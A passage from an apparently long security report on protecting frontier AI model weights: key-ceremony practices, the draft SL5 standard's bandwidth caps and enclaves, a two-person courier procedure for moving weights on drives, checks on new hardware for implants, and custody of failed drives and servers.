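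Participants can also review changes to the script beforehand. ICANN's *Root DNSSEC KSK Ceremony 29 Changes* highlights the changes in yellow and summarizes them. One addition was a list of words for reading hashes aloud, since people make fewer mistakes with words than with long strings of letters and digits.

Between ceremonies, the equipment stays in numbered tamper-evident bags inside safes. Packet Clearing House is a nonprofit that ran similar ceremonies for other domains, and its *DNSSEC Key Ceremony Script* (2012) describes the bag check. One person opens the safe and signs its log. The administrator takes out each item, records its bag number and puts it on a table that everyone can see. The administrator then reads out the HSM's bag and serial numbers while an outside witness checks the bag number against the script from the previous ceremony.

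The root ceremonies use the same kind of check. If someone had opened the bag and put the HSM in a new one, the new bag's number would not match the public script, which people all over the world may already have downloaded. The script therefore serves the same purpose as the Navy's central office. The check still relies on a bag that cannot be opened and resealed without leaving signs.

The ceremonies also divide the work. ICANN's *ABC DNSSEC Key Ceremony Scripts* (2012), a demonstration version, has separate roles for the safe controller, the system administrator, the security officer, an internal witness and three external witnesses. At the end, everyone signs the same copy and records their name, citizenship, and the date and time. The external witnesses make it harder to collude on a false entry because they do not report to the same manager as the staff.

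Moving a key between the two sites takes two ceremonies. Staff generate the key at one site, seal an encrypted backup in a numbered bag, and carry it to the other site. There, a second group checks the bag number against the first ceremony's record before loading the backup into that site's HSMs. New HSMs also arrive in numbered bags, and the participants check their serial numbers before using them. An AI company could move the key-encryption keys for its drives in the same way.

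ICANN has recently had to replace both the hardware and the key. It generated a new key in April 2023 but set it aside because the maker of its HSMs was leaving the market. ICANN then chose HSMs from another company and generated another key on them at Culpeper in April 2024. It later copied this key to El Segundo, and began publishing it in January 2025 so that computers around the world could add it as a trusted key. In July 2025, *Root KSK Ceremony 58* produced a signing log for an extended phase of the rollover to the new key. ICANN scheduled the new key to start signing on October 11, 2026.

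The old hardware stayed in the ceremony records until it was destroyed. The files from *Root KSK Ceremony 62*, held in August 2026, include a destruction certificate for the critical components of two HSMs. Anyone with the earlier scripts can trace each device from one ceremony to the next without relying on a single inventory database.

The ceremonies are too slow for thousands of drives, and an AI company could not safely publish its shipping schedule or footage of its vaults. It could hold ceremonies for the few HSMs that protect its key-encryption keys and give the scripts and footage to an outside auditor. For ordinary drives, serial numbers, receipts signed by both sides and an alarm that quickly flags overdue drives would give much of the benefit at far lower cost.

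## Moving model weights between data centers on physical media

Most companies probably send model weights between data centers over a network, which is much less trouble than moving drives with sealed cases, separate keys and signed receipts. The main published case for using drives is in the draft SL5 standard. It caps how fast data can leave the building over a network and requires physical media for larger transfers, on the premise that no network connection can be trusted to carry a frontier model out.

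### Why the draft standard puts weights on drives

Thiergart and colleagues released version 0.1 of the draft in March 2026. It describes one network inside another. The outer one, the SL5 Network, has no connection to the internet, but it can join several sites, including offices, over encrypted links. Inside it are Weight Enclaves, which hold the weights and the machines that need direct access to them. Each enclave stays in one building, and no network link may directly connect two enclaves. (The draft's wording is "a single physical facility". It also has rules for enclave traffic between buildings, so a compact campus might qualify.)

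Hardware at the edge of each enclave limits the outbound data rate. The limit is there for the intruder nobody has noticed. Suppose that the cap is 1 megabit per second and that someone inside the enclave tries to send out a 2 TB model:

2,000,000,000,000 bytes × 8 = 16,000,000,000,000 bits

16,000,000,000,000 bits ÷ 1,000,000 bits per second = 16,000,000 seconds, or about 185 days

The 1-megabit figure is only an example. The draft leaves each company to choose a cap based on the size of its models and lists the right thresholds among its open questions. The table shows how much the choice matters for a model with one trillion parameters.

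| Outbound cap | Compressed copy (0.5 TB) | Weights (2 TB) | Training checkpoint (14 TB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 kilobits per second | 1.3 years | 5 years | 35 years |
| 1 megabit per second | 46 days | 185 days | 3.5 years |
| 10 megabits per second | 5 days | 19 days | 130 days |
| 1 gigabit per second | 1.1 hours | 4.4 hours | 31 hours |

Security plans should assume that a thief inside the enclave could compress the weights before sending them, since models often work almost as well with four bits per parameter as with 16.

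Legitimate output has to fit under the same cap. At about four bytes of text per token (a word or part of a word), 1 megabit per second carries roughly 31,000 tokens per second. That could be enough for a company's own researchers but not for a popular public service. The draft mainly concerns companies that use their models for internal AI research, and it suggests removing a model's reasoning before its answers leave the enclave. It also acknowledges that the cap works only if the weights are much larger than the outputs that have to leave.

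A courier who delivers 2 TB in 12 hours, door to door, averages about 370 megabits per second, or 370 times the cap.

Starting in 2015, Amazon's cloud business lent customers rugged storage boxes called Snowballs for shipping data by ordinary carrier. To protect the data, Amazon relied on encryption rather than on the driver, using 256-bit keys that were not stored on the boxes.

Weights may also have to reach sites built only to run models. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes SL5 facilities that use data diodes, devices that let data flow in only one direction. RAND thinks these facilities can be built now with proven technology. An inward-facing diode could let weights in but not out, but the weights would first have to leave their training site. NVIDIA has a reference design for running a developer's model on a customer's premises while the developer keeps exclusive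 control of the weights. If the customer's site has no outside connection, the weights have to arrive on a drive.

### What the draft leaves open

The draft requires "appropriate physical safeguards" for these shipments but does not specify any. It does not cover the number of couriers, the type of seal, who holds the key, or what to do if the drive is late.

Thiergart and colleagues organized the draft as an overlay, a set of additions to NIST's catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53. The draft covers ten of the catalogue's 20 control families. It omits media protection and maintenance, the two families that would deal most directly with drives in transit and failed parts.

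The designers call the draft a partial overlay, limited to measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips. It may omit courier rules because a company can write them in a few months, not because the designers think drives need no protection. They also expect most controls from existing high-security baselines to apply, and the complete version is to build on the US Defense Department's requirements for cloud systems that hold secret information.

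The draft's two-person rules do not require a second person to accompany the media in transit. Two-person integrity (TPI) applies only inside Red Zones, the hardened areas where protected information may be present. Dual authorization, in which at least one of the two people must be a weight custodian, covers the decision to export the weights.

### The baseline rule, MP-5

The control that fills part of this gap is MP-5, on media transport, in SP 800-53. It has four requirements for media outside controlled areas. The organization must:

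- protect and control the types of media it has chosen to cover, using safeguards it has also chosen;
- remain accountable for the media throughout the trip;
- document the transport;
- allow only authorized people to take part.

An optional addition, MP-5(3), requires an identified custodian during transport. FedRAMP, the US government's program for approving cloud services, specifies some of the details that MP-5 leaves open. It requires digital media to be encrypted with government-validated cryptography before they leave a controlled area.

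MP-5 is a sound but loose rule. A company could comply with an encrypted drive, a tracking number and either one named employee or an outside courier firm. The rule doesn't require a second person, a separate route for the key or an inspection of the seal. Those requirements have to come from the rules for cryptographic keys or from the company itself.

### What RAND, developers and the EU ask for

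RAND's 2024 study of weight security focused on keeping weights where they are. At SL2, it recommended that unencrypted weights never cross public or unencrypted channels. SL3 added central control of storage, dedicated devices for weights and routine sweeps for unauthorized devices. SL4 added hardware limits on output. SL5 added a completely isolated network and transfer policies that would stop even people with approved access from taking large amounts of data out of the room.

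The SL5 measures also included protection equivalent to that for top-secret and compartmented intelligence. Taken literally, this would apply the one-courier rule for top-secret documents rather than the stricter rule for keys.

A later guide, RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, lists controls for the weights of deployed models. They include storing weights on secure servers and encrypting them at rest and in transit, but none covers carrying a drive.

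Companies that sign the safety and security chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, agree to keep an internal registry of every device and location where unreleased weights are stored. They also agree to encrypt the weights in transit and at rest, as appropriate, with at least 256 bits of security. A transfer drive stores weights, so it belongs in the registry, and moving it by courier changes its location. The code has no rules for couriers, seals or receipts.

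The public frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published in 2025 were more general. They described attackers to stop or broad kinds of control, but did not set out a procedure for transporting media. Companies have since revised some of these frameworks, and may have internal transport rules that they have good reason not to publish. In May 2025, Anthropic announced that it had begun limiting outbound bandwidth from the systems that hold its weights, which is the same basic idea as the draft's cap, and that access to the weights required two people's authorization.

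Developers' commitments vary widely even on basic security. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some have committed to protecting weights against criminal syndicates and insiders, while others have made no public security commitments. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo criticized two companies' plans as of 2025. Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that could substantially increase someone's ability to cause mass casualties, and OpenAI committed to no concrete security measures for models that raised the risk of biological or chemical terrorism.

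### A worked transfer

No published standard sets out a full two-person procedure for transferring model weights, so the one below combines existing rules. The dual authorization and approved software come from the draft SL5 standard, and the record-keeping comes from MP-5. The two-person handling, seal checks and separate keys follow the rules for handling cryptographic keys. In this example, Site A is sending a 2 TB model to Site B.

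| Step | Who acts | What they record | What stops the transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Authorization | A weight custodian and a security officer from another department | Coded model name, reason, destination, expected arrival | Either person refuses |
| 2. Export | Two operators inside Site A's enclave | Program version, drive serial number | The program or drive is not on the approved list |
| 3. Encryption | The same operators, with a new data key from a hardware security module (HSM) | The key's reference number, never the key | Any readable file on the drive |
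| 4. Hash | The same operators, who read the whole drive back | Signed hashes of the encrypted data and of the weights, with the shipment number | The data read back do not match |
| 5. Sealing | The operators, while both couriers watch | Seal number and photograph | A damaged seal or a wrong number |
| 6. Escort | Two couriers, one chosen by each site | Every stop, handover and seal check | A broken seal, or a period when nobody was watching |
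| 7. Inspection | Two inspectors at Site B, working separately | Seal, serial number, hash of the encrypted data | Any mismatch, or a late arrival that nobody can explain |
| 8. Key release | The custodian and security officer at Site A | The inspectors' report and the time of release | No report, or one that they cannot confirm |
| 9. Verification | Two operators inside Site B's enclave | Signature and hash of the decrypted weights | Either check fails |
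| 10. Erasure | The same operators | Serial number, method, both signatures | An open investigation |

The export is the most dangerous step, because it is the last time the weights are readable at Site A. Under the draft, an enclave can run only tested and signed software, and nobody may write code there interactively, so the operators can't improvise a copying script. The company should go further and approve an export program that can write only encrypted output. It also has to count the drives that enter and leave the room, since two dishonest operators could otherwise make a second encrypted copy and wait for a chance to get the key.

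The draft bans cameras from Red Zones, so the operators can't take the photograph in step 5 there. They can seal the case in the Red Zone, then photograph it in a guarded room just outside before the couriers take it.

Step 8 is simplest if Site B's HSM already holds a key-encryption key that couriers delivered on an earlier trip, possibly split among several people. Site A then encrypts the data key with that key and sends the result over the SL5 Network. The message is so small that no sensible cap would delay it. This method does not rely on elliptic-curve cryptography, so a weakness in that cryptography would not expose the data key.

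This procedure takes at least ten people if the operators and inspectors at Site B are different. A smaller company could let the same pair at Site B inspect and verify, but it must not let a courier approve the transfer or release the key, because that would put the drive and the key within one person's reach. Choosing one courier from each site helps keep the two couriers independent of each other.

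Most failed checks will have innocent causes, and the response should depend on which check failed. If the case is late but intact, and the couriers can account for every minute, Site A can release the key. If the seal doesn't match, Site A should permanently withhold the key and send another drive encrypted with a new key. If the seal matches but the hash doesn't, a faulty drive is the most likely explanation, but the company should keep the drive for examination instead of erasing it. A wrong serial number is the most worrying failure because it suggests that someone has swapped the drive, so nobody should plug it in.

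Even a drive that passes inspection could carry malware into Site B's enclave, although the enclave has no outside connections. In 2021 the security company ESET reviewed 17 sets of malicious tools built to attack such isolated networks, and all of them used USB drives. The inspectors should therefore check the hash on an isolated computer that holds no weights. The company could then copy the encrypted data to a drive that has never left Site B, so that the drive that traveled never enters the enclave.

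The operators should erase the drive even though its data are encrypted, because anyone who later gets the data key could read them. They must also delete that key from the HSM once the weights are in permanent storage. Once the drive has left the data center, it would need the same acceptance tests as new hardware before reuse, so the company may as well destroy it.

### Daily couriers for distributed training

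These procedures take little staff time if shipments are occasional. If each shipment takes 40 hours of staff time and a company sends a new model to three other sites every month, its 36 shipments a year take 1,440 hours, less than one full-time job.

When a model is trained across several sites, each site computes an update, a set of changes to the weights, and the sites have to combine their updates. An update contains about as many numbers as the model. Thiergart and colleagues raise the possibility of exchanging updates on physical media once a day during reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts at tasks. They call the example speculative and warn that distributed training may be infeasible under their rules.

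Two sites that each send a drive to the other every day would make 730 shipments a year. At 40 staff hours each, that is 29,200 hours, or about 16 full-time staff. A company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on training can afford that, but the repeated risk of theft is harder to accept. If one shipment in 10,000 is copied without detection, the chance of at least one such copy in a year is 0.4% with 36 shipments and 7% with 730. A stolen update is much less useful than a stolen model, but a thief who already has an old copy of the weights could use the update to make that copy current. An altered update could also damage the model at both sites, so the signature check matters more here than usual.

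It is uncertain whether the training would work. In 2023, Google DeepMind researchers trained language models with DiLoCo, a method in which separate groups of machines combined their results only once every 500 steps. Reinforcement learning steps can be slow because the model has to generate many answers before it learns from them. At three minutes a step, a day has 480 steps, which is close to DiLoCo's interval. Ordinary pretraining, at perhaps 20 seconds a step, has more than 4,000 steps a day. The draft's choice of reinforcement learning therefore makes sense, though DiLoCo's experiments used far smaller models.

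Sending compressed updates over the network might avoid the couriers altogether. A cap of 1 megabit per second allows 10.8 gigabytes a day, and an uncompressed 2 TB update is 185 times too large, but updates can be compressed much further than finished weights. In 2025, researchers reported good results from SparseLoCo, which sends only 1% to 3% of the values in an update, at two bits each. For a trillion parameters, that is roughly 13 to 32 gigabytes, including the positions of the values. A link capped at 3 megabits per second could carry it in a day, and stealing the full 2 TB at that rate would still take two months. The updates would have to travel through the wider SL5 Network, since the enclaves can't connect directly. Nobody has shown that this works for a frontier model, but it looks more promising than 730 courier trips a year.

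### Could an encrypted link replace the couriers?

The draft lists as an open question whether any long-distance connection can withstand attacks by the most capable states, even with several encryption devices in series. It allows links between sites on the SL5 Network if they use at least two such devices from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one doesn't expose the data. It does not allow the same links between enclaves.

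This seems inconsistent at first, because encryption is no stronger on a drive than on a cable. A spy who records the traffic on the cable gets the same unreadable data as one who copies the drive. The US government sends top-secret information over long-distance links protected by devices it certifies itself, which the draft says meet a higher standard than the commercial devices the draft requires. Governments have traditionally sent keys by courier and messages over networks. An AI company could likewise have two people carry a 32-byte key and send the 2 TB of weights over a fiber-optic cable.

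The better argument for drives is that they limit when the sites are connected, not that they keep the weights secret in transit. A drive connects the sites only when about ten people have agreed to it, while a fast network link is always there. An attacker who finds a flaw in the devices at the ends of the link can use it from another continent, at any hour, as often as necessary. The link also gives an intruder in one enclave a route to the other, which makes the two much closer to a single enclave and defeats the purpose of separating them.

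However, moving weights by courier brings risks that sending them over a cable does not, including robbery, coercion and infected drives. The experts RAND interviewed for its 2024 study disagreed sharply about capping outbound data. Some thought caps were extremely useful and would hardly affect legitimate work, while others said they were ineffective and severely harmful to it.

For a few dozen transfers a year, drives seem the better choice against the most capable attackers, because the extra burden is small and the data centers never need a fast connection between them. For daily exchanges, a slow, capped link carrying compressed updates seems better. Better hardware could change this. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, proposes hardware-enforced protection for weights that would go beyond today's trusted execution environments. If readable weights could never leave such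 hardware, the way the encrypted copy traveled would matter much less.

### Would companies accept the isolation?

Couriers would probably be easy for a company to adopt. Keeping each model in one building, with no interactive coding near the weights and only a low-bandwidth connection to everyone else, would change its work more. Lisa Thiergart, the draft's lead author, said in her May 2025 talk *Security* that the extreme compartmentalization typical of US government programs would reduce AI companies' productivity too much, and that leading engineers did not want to move to remote data center sites. The draft partly addresses the relocation problem by letting offices in cities join the SL5 Network, while only the weights and the machines that use them stay in the enclaves.

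Competition is also an obstacle to isolation. Nevo argued that a company that invests heavily in security puts itself at a disadvantage if its rivals don't do the same. Each company also bears only part of the harm that a theft would cause, so it has too little reason to prevent one. This suggests that isolation will come late, or only when a government requires it or pays for it.

Still, there are signs that AI developers are interested. The draft's acknowledgments include security leaders from Anthropic and OpenAI, though they don't necessarily endorse all of it. According to MATS, an AI safety research program, the team behind the draft is building mock SL5 data centers in coordination with frontier developers. The team says it aims to let companies activate SL5 within months of deciding to, without having to operate at that level beforehand.

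Companies can make some preparations with almost no burden on researchers. *Things I'd suggest to an AI lab CISO*, a post for chief information security officers, recommends starting with work such as laying extra cables without using them yet, or finding out which websites employees would need replaced on an isolated network. A company could also run transfer drills, sending a drive of random data between two sites every few months to find out how often the paperwork, seals or couriers fail.

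A company could also use the ten steps for its existing shipments without adopting the rest of the draft. The steps would protect the drive, but they wouldn't stop a thief from sending the same weights out over an uncapped connection.

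## Installing new hardware and replacing failed parts

New servers usually come from the factory by ordinary freight because they hold no weights yet, but an attacker may have hidden something inside them on the way. Replacement parts carry the same risk, and the old parts sent out after a repair may still hold data.

### Interception in transit

The best-documented attacker of hardware in transit is the US government. NSA's *Stealthy Techniques Can Crack Some of SIGINT's Hardest Targets* (2010), an internal article, describes how agency employees diverted shipments of servers and routers to a secret location, installed beacons, repackaged the equipment and sent it on to the buyers. A beacon is a hidden component or program that contacts the attacker over the network. The journalist Glenn Greenwald published the article in 2014. One of the beacons first made contact after several months,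 so a few weeks of normal behavior is weak evidence that a new machine has not been tampered with.

The Intercept's *Everybody Does It* identifies the buyer in that case as Syria's state telephone company. It describes a second operation, in which the NSA intercepted an order from a Chinese manufacturer for a network that carried classified phone calls. According to an internal slide, the agency had learned in detail how the target bought its hardware and was well placed for future opportunities. An AI company should therefore guard its purchase orders, because an interceptor could learn from them what hardware is coming, from whom and when.

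No government or company appears to have publicly confirmed a later case of this kind. In the closest case, US authorities reportedly hid location trackers in some shipments of AI servers to catch smugglers, as Reuters described in *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China* (The Nation, Thailand, 2025). Two unnamed sources told Reuters about a 2024 shipment with trackers on the boxes, in the packaging and inside the Dell servers. The Decoder's *U.S. authorities have reportedly embedded secret GPS trackers in shipments* said the US government had not officially confirmed the practice. A tracker only reports where a server is, but anyone who can put one inside a server could also put a more harmful device there.

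Other attacks took place at the factory. In September 2024, thousands of pagers bought by the Lebanese group Hezbollah exploded. The explosives seem to have been put in during production, and Israel's prime minister later acknowledged approving the operation. The Hacker News' *China-Made ZBT Routers Ship With Two Implants Giving Unauthenticated Attackers Root Access* (2026) reported that the security company VulnCheck disclosed in August 2026 two implants in the firmware of a Chinese manufacturer's routers, either of which lets a remote attacker take full control. Bloomberg's 2018 story about spy chips on Supermicro server boards is much weaker evidence, because Apple, Amazon and Supermicro denied it and two of its named sources doubted its conclusions.

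Plain theft is a more common problem. In October 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Data center gear is being hijacked in transit* reported, citing NBC, that thieves had taken more than $100 million of computing and related equipment in transit since June. Some faked GPS signals, so GPS tracking doesn't prove a truck kept to its route. If the police recover a stolen server, the company should assume someone has opened it.

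### Five checks before a server goes into use

For NIST, Diamond, Grayson and colleagues (2022), in *Validating the Integrity of Computing Devices*, built a prototype system for checking deliveries, using equipment from Dell, HPE, Intel, Seagate and others. They recommended keeping a new machine on a quarantine network until it passes. Their checks are all electronic, so a company has to add the physical ones. For a new server, a full sequence would be:

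1. Two inspectors compare the seals and serial numbers with a list that the manufacturer sent separately.
2. They check the server's parts against a list that the manufacturer signed at the factory.
3. They have the server, its drives and its accelerators attest to their identity and firmware.
4. They compare the reported firmware with the manufacturer's published values.
5. They send a few randomly chosen machines for physical inspection.

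The signed list in step 2 is called a platform certificate. It names the server's parts and a security chip in that particular server, so nobody can pass the list off as another machine's. Dell's software first confirms that the signature traces back to Dell. It then verifies that the server's management controller, a small built-in computer for remote administration, holds a secret key created at the factory. Finally, it compares the server's parts with the list and logs any that someone has swapped or removed. These checks run without a network connection, which suits an isolated Weight Enclave.

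Drives can go through a similar test. In the prototype, the computer sent a Seagate drive a timestamp, and the drive signed a reply with its own key. For the firmware check, the computer sent 16 random bytes so that the drive could not reuse an old answer. The drive returned a signed message containing hashes of its firmware. To check these hashes, the company needs the correct values from the manufacturer before the drives arrive.

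For accelerators, the draft SL5 standard is more demanding. Thiergart and colleagues want accelerators that can prove their identity and configuration without relying on the server around them, and that reject any firmware the manufacturer has not signed. Three of the draft's controls cover acceptance and tampering:

- SR-5(2) requires the company to test a sample of accelerators before accepting them. The testers confirm that the server cannot read protected memory, that attestation produces valid proofs, and that the accelerator rejects unsigned firmware.
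- SR-9 requires tamper protection wherever an accelerator holds unencrypted data, and an enhancement, SR-9(1), extends anti-tamper measures to the chip's design and manufacture.
- SR-10 calls for physical inspection of critical hardware before first use and periodically afterward, with methods such as X-rays, material analysis and electrical tests.

Each check has its own blind spot:

| Check | What it can catch | What it cannot detect |
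|---|---|---|
| Seals and serial numbers | A crude opening, a swapped machine | A skillful opening, or anything done at the factory |
| Signed component list | A listed part that someone replaced or removed | An extra part that does not report its presence, or an altered part that still gives the right serial number |
| Attestation | An impostor machine, or altered firmware in the parts it measures | Changes in parts it does not measure, or an impostor with a stolen signing key |
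| Firmware verification | Code that did not come from the manufacturer | Malicious code that the manufacturer shipped, or flaws in genuine code |
| Sampled inspection | Extra chips and altered circuit boards | Anything in a machine outside the sample, and most changes inside a chip |

Firmware verification is not enough if the manufacturer is dishonest. In the routers that VulnCheck examined, the implants were part of the firmware as shipped, so a comparison with the manufacturer's own values would have found nothing wrong. The best protection is to choose a different manufacturer.

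The evidence that the electronic checks work is also limited. Diamond and colleagues gave Intel's software the parts list for a different machine, and the check correctly failed. They simulated another component swap on a virtual machine. But they described their work as a prototype, not a red-team exercise, so nobody tried to defeat the check as a real attacker would. Thiergart and colleagues add that the makers of commercial accelerators do not design against physical attacks, which include tampering by someone who intercepts a server and has it on a workbench.

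Physical inspection fills some of these gaps, but it can't clear a server completely. Joe FitzPatrick, a hardware security trainer, told The Intercept that servers have dozens of components with firmware and hundreds of active components. In his view, confirming that a server is truly clean would take destructive testing against a known good example, which is difficult or impossible to define. The tested server also couldn't be installed afterward.

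Sampling therefore works much better against widespread tampering than against a single interception. Suppose a company inspects 30 servers out of a delivery of 1,000, and the inspection always finds an implant. If an attacker has altered 10% of the servers, the chance that at least one is in the sample is:

1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 96%

If the attacker has altered only one server, the chance that a sample of 30 includes it is 3%. This is the more realistic case, because the NSA intercepted particular shipments to particular buyers. The draft standard doesn't specify a sample size, and no affordable sample would help much. Quickly X-raying every network card and management controller and comparing the images with those of trusted parts would probably help more than taking 30 servers apart.

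Two-person integrity (TPI) matters at this stage because a single inspector could plant a device and then sign the report. Two people should stay with a server from when they break the seal until it is in its rack. If it is stored after passing inspection, they should reseal it.

Spare parts need the same checks, and they give an attacker a better target. If a company orders a network card for a particular failed server, anyone who sees the order knows where the card is going. A company can avoid this by buying spares in bulk, testing them in advance and picking one at random for each repair.

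### A failed drive

A drive flagged as failed is often still readable. Monitoring software may flag it for slow responses or a growing number of errors long before it stops working. Some solid-state drives switch to read-only mode when they wear out, so an erase command can fail even though someone could still copy everything on the drive. Even when a drive's controller is dead, the memory chips keep their data, and a laboratory may be able to recover it.

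The drive's own encryption might protect the data, but some drives have had serious encryption flaws, and nobody can check this on a dead drive. If the drive ever held readable weights, the company should assume it still does.

Warranty terms can conflict with two-person custody of failed drives. The vendor typically sends a replacement and expects the failed drive back, and it may charge the customer if the drive doesn't arrive. The drive then goes to a repair depot, where a technician may test it, refurbish it or send it on to the manufacturer, all outside the AI company's custody rules.

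Dell's Keep Your Hard Drive and HPE's Defective Media Retention, both sold as options, let a customer keep a failed drive and still receive its replacement. Both vendors also sell broader versions for other parts that may retain data. A company that rents its servers needs the data center operator to promise that it can keep failed drives, because the operator's technicians will replace them and the operator's vendor will want them back.

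The draft SL5 standard has no rules for failed drives, but a procedure adapted from the rules for keys could have six steps:

1. The monitoring software, not a technician, opens the repair request and gives the drive's serial number and slot.
2. Two qualified people go to the rack and compare both with the label on the drive before they take it out. Pulling the wrong drive is an easy mistake, and it puts a healthy copy of the data in someone's hands.
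3. They install a spare that has already passed the acceptance checks.
4. They put the old drive into a locked container with a slot like a mailbox's. The container needs two locks, with different people holding the keys, and it stays in the same guarded room.
5. They both sign one log entry that covers both drives.
6. The server reports the serial number of the new drive, and the request closes only if the number matches the log.

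The log entry might look like this:

| Time | Server and slot | Drive removed | Drive installed | Container | Signed by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 10:40 | 0417, slot 6 | S7K-20931 | S9M-55102 | C-12 | Two technicians |

Recording the serial numbers of each removed drive and its replacement together lets staff detect a missing drive by counting. Suppose a site has 100,000 drives in its servers and 500 spares. After 30 swaps, it should have 100,000 drives in the servers, 470 spares and 30 removed drives in the containers. If the containers hold only 29, one drive is missing. Separate logs for removals and installations would contain the same information, but someone would have to match their entries.

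A dishonest technician might make a good drive look faulty, perhaps by loosening it, to have a reason to remove it, and the count would not reveal this. The locked container limits what the technician can do with the drive next, and having a second person present limits it further. The company can also look for technicians, racks or shifts with unusually many failures, and compare each replacement request with the drive's error history.

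### A failed server or accelerator

When a whole server fails, the obvious precaution is to take out the data drives. Several other parts also keep data without power:

| Part | What may remain on it |
|---|---|
| Small startup drives, often attached directly to the motherboard | The operating system, passwords, logs and possibly cached weights |
| Storage controller with a protected cache | Data on its way to a drive when the power failed |
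| Advanced network card with its own processor and storage | Network keys, software and sometimes large files |
| Persistent memory modules, in servers that have them | Whatever was in memory, possibly including weights |
| Management controller | Administrator passwords, network addresses and logs |
| Security chip | Keys that identify the server or unlock its drives |
| Firmware chips on the motherboard, accelerators and other parts | Settings, and any malicious code |

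Many servers use a security chip to unlock their encrypted drives automatically at startup. Someone who steals the whole server may be able to switch it on and let it decrypt the drives, whereas a drive stolen on its own yields only ciphertext. Technicians should therefore separate the drives from the server before either leaves the room, including the startup drives, which are the easiest to miss.

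Some repairs require the vendor's technician. The draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues would require a fully cleared employee to escort the technician continuously through any area that may hold protected weights and to log everything the technician does. The technician's laptop and diagnostic drive deserve as much attention as the technician. A company could supply its own laptop for the job and keep it afterward.

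An accelerator is easier to send back to the vendor than a drive, since its main memory loses the weights when the power is off. But it keeps the secret key that proves its identity, which a thief might use to request a data key. The company should therefore remove the accelerator from its approved list when it comes out of the rack, not when the vendor confirms receipt. Any unit the vendor sends back has to go through all the acceptance checks, because it may be a refurbished replacement, and even the original has been out of custody.

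After a repair, the server no longer matches its signed component list, so the next check will fail. Diamond and colleagues tried several remedies, including a delta certificate, a short signed record of the change that the server's owner can issue and attach to the manufacturer's original. For Dell servers, Dell's technicians generated a new list and sent it to the manufacturer for signing. Delta certificates suit an isolated network better because no file has to go to the manufacturer. They also suit two-person custody because the owner can require two people to approve each one. A technician who can sign alone can add an implant to the official record.

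### How many parts fail

The number of swaps decides how practical all this is. Take a site with 12,500 servers and eight drives in each, or 100,000 drives. If 1% fail every year:

100,000 × 0.01 = 1,000 failed drives a year, or nearly three a day

Published rates vary around that figure. The storage company Backblaze reported an annual failure rate of 1.57% for its hard disks in 2024. AI servers mostly use solid-state drives, which seem to last longer. In a 2020 study of about 1.4 million solid-state drives in NetApp business storage systems, Stathis Maneas and colleagues found that customers replaced an average of 0.22% a year, although the rate for some models was several times higher.

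Suppose that a swap takes 30 minutes, including the paperwork. The last column shows the extra time for a second person.

| Annual failure rate | Failed drives a year | Failed drives a day | Extra staff time a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.22% (NetApp) | 220 | 0.6 | 110 hours |
| 1% (round figure) | 1,000 | 2.7 | 500 hours |
| 1.57% (Backblaze) | 1,570 | 4.3 | 785 hours |

The second person adds less than half of one full-time job, even at the highest rate. Keeping the failed drives is also affordable. Buying 1,570 replacements at full price, an assumed $3,000 each, would cost $4.7 million a year. By comparison, the site's accelerators alone would have cost $3 billion, with eight per server at perhaps $30,000 each.

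Accelerators fail much more often. In 2024, Meta reported on 54 days of training its Llama 3 model on 16,384 accelerators. Faulty accelerators or their memory caused 220 unexpected interruptions. If each one had required a replacement, the annual rate would be:

220 ÷ 16,384 × 365 ÷ 54 ≈ 9%

That rate is probably too high, since a restart can fix some faults. For the 100,000 accelerators at the example site, it would mean about 9,000 replacements a year, or 25 a day. Most of the work in a two-person rule would therefore come from accelerators, which hold no weights once unplugged, rather than from drives, which still hold weights after removal.

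### Is a second person practical?

An operations manager could fairly object that the average of 785 hours doesn't reflect the real problem, which is that parts can fail at any hour. Staffing one position around the clock takes about five people, and a second technician there only to watch drive swaps would be idle nearly all the time.

At SL5, the draft standard already requires two people for all work in protected areas, even changing a light bulb. A two-person swap adds only the requirement that both people know enough about drives to notice a wrong step. At lower security levels, a company has to decide whether the second person is worth it, and several alternatives could reduce the number of two-person swaps. The table uses Backblaze's rate.

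| Approach | Drive swaps that need two people | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Every swap, as soon as a drive fails | 1,570 a year, at any hour | Two trained people on every shift |
| Weekly rounds | 1,570 a year, in 52 visits | Failed drives wait in the racks |
| Drives that only ever hold ciphertext | Possibly none | One readable file breaks the assumption |
| Servers without drives | 31 a year, if central storage has 2,000 drives | Central storage has to load every server |
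| Only machines that hold readable weights | 157 a year, if 10% of servers do | The company has to know which ones |

The simplest change is to replace failed drives in weekly rounds. About 30 would accumulate each week, and two people could probably replace them all in a one-day visit. Leaving a failed drive in its guarded rack makes it no easier to steal, and a server can usually run without one of its eight drives.

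The same weekly schedule would be expensive for accelerators. If one failed accelerator takes its whole server out of use and waits an average of 3.5 days for replacement, about 87 servers, containing almost $21 million worth of accelerators, would be idle at any time. With daily rounds, about 12 would be idle. So drives can wait for the weekly visit, but accelerators need a daily one, with the second person concentrating on what goes into the server.

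Keeping only ciphertext on the drives removes more of the risk than any other approach, provided that the drives hold no unencrypted weights. Serving software may have saved a readable copy, and nobody would notice until a drive failed. The company should check for such copies while the drives still work. A scanning program can look for the markers at the start of model files and for data that shrink when compressed, since well-encrypted data do not shrink.

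Using servers without drives is more reliable than relying on software not to save the weights, because there is no drive to leave a copy on. These servers load the weights from central storage straight into memory. A 2 TB model takes 40 seconds over a 400-gigabit link at full speed, but thousands of servers restarting together would have to share the storage system's capacity. Central storage also makes custody easier by concentrating the remaining risk in a few racks, which two people can watch properly. The company must also remove the small startup drives, or it will still depend on the software not saving the weights to them.

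A rule limited to machines with readable weights works only if the list of those machines is accurate. A server that ran a harmless test last month may have served a frontier model the month before, so a drive's status should depend on everything it has ever held. If the records are incomplete, staff should treat the drive as if it holds readable weights.

A company below SL5 should probably remove local drives where it can, encrypt the rest, and have two people collect failed drives once a week. It could let one technician handle drives that have passed repeated scans, as long as those drives still go into the locked container. Encrypting the old drive doesn't protect against an implant in its replacement, so a company that drops the second person for removals should still require two people for installations.

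## Decommissioning and destroying drives and servers

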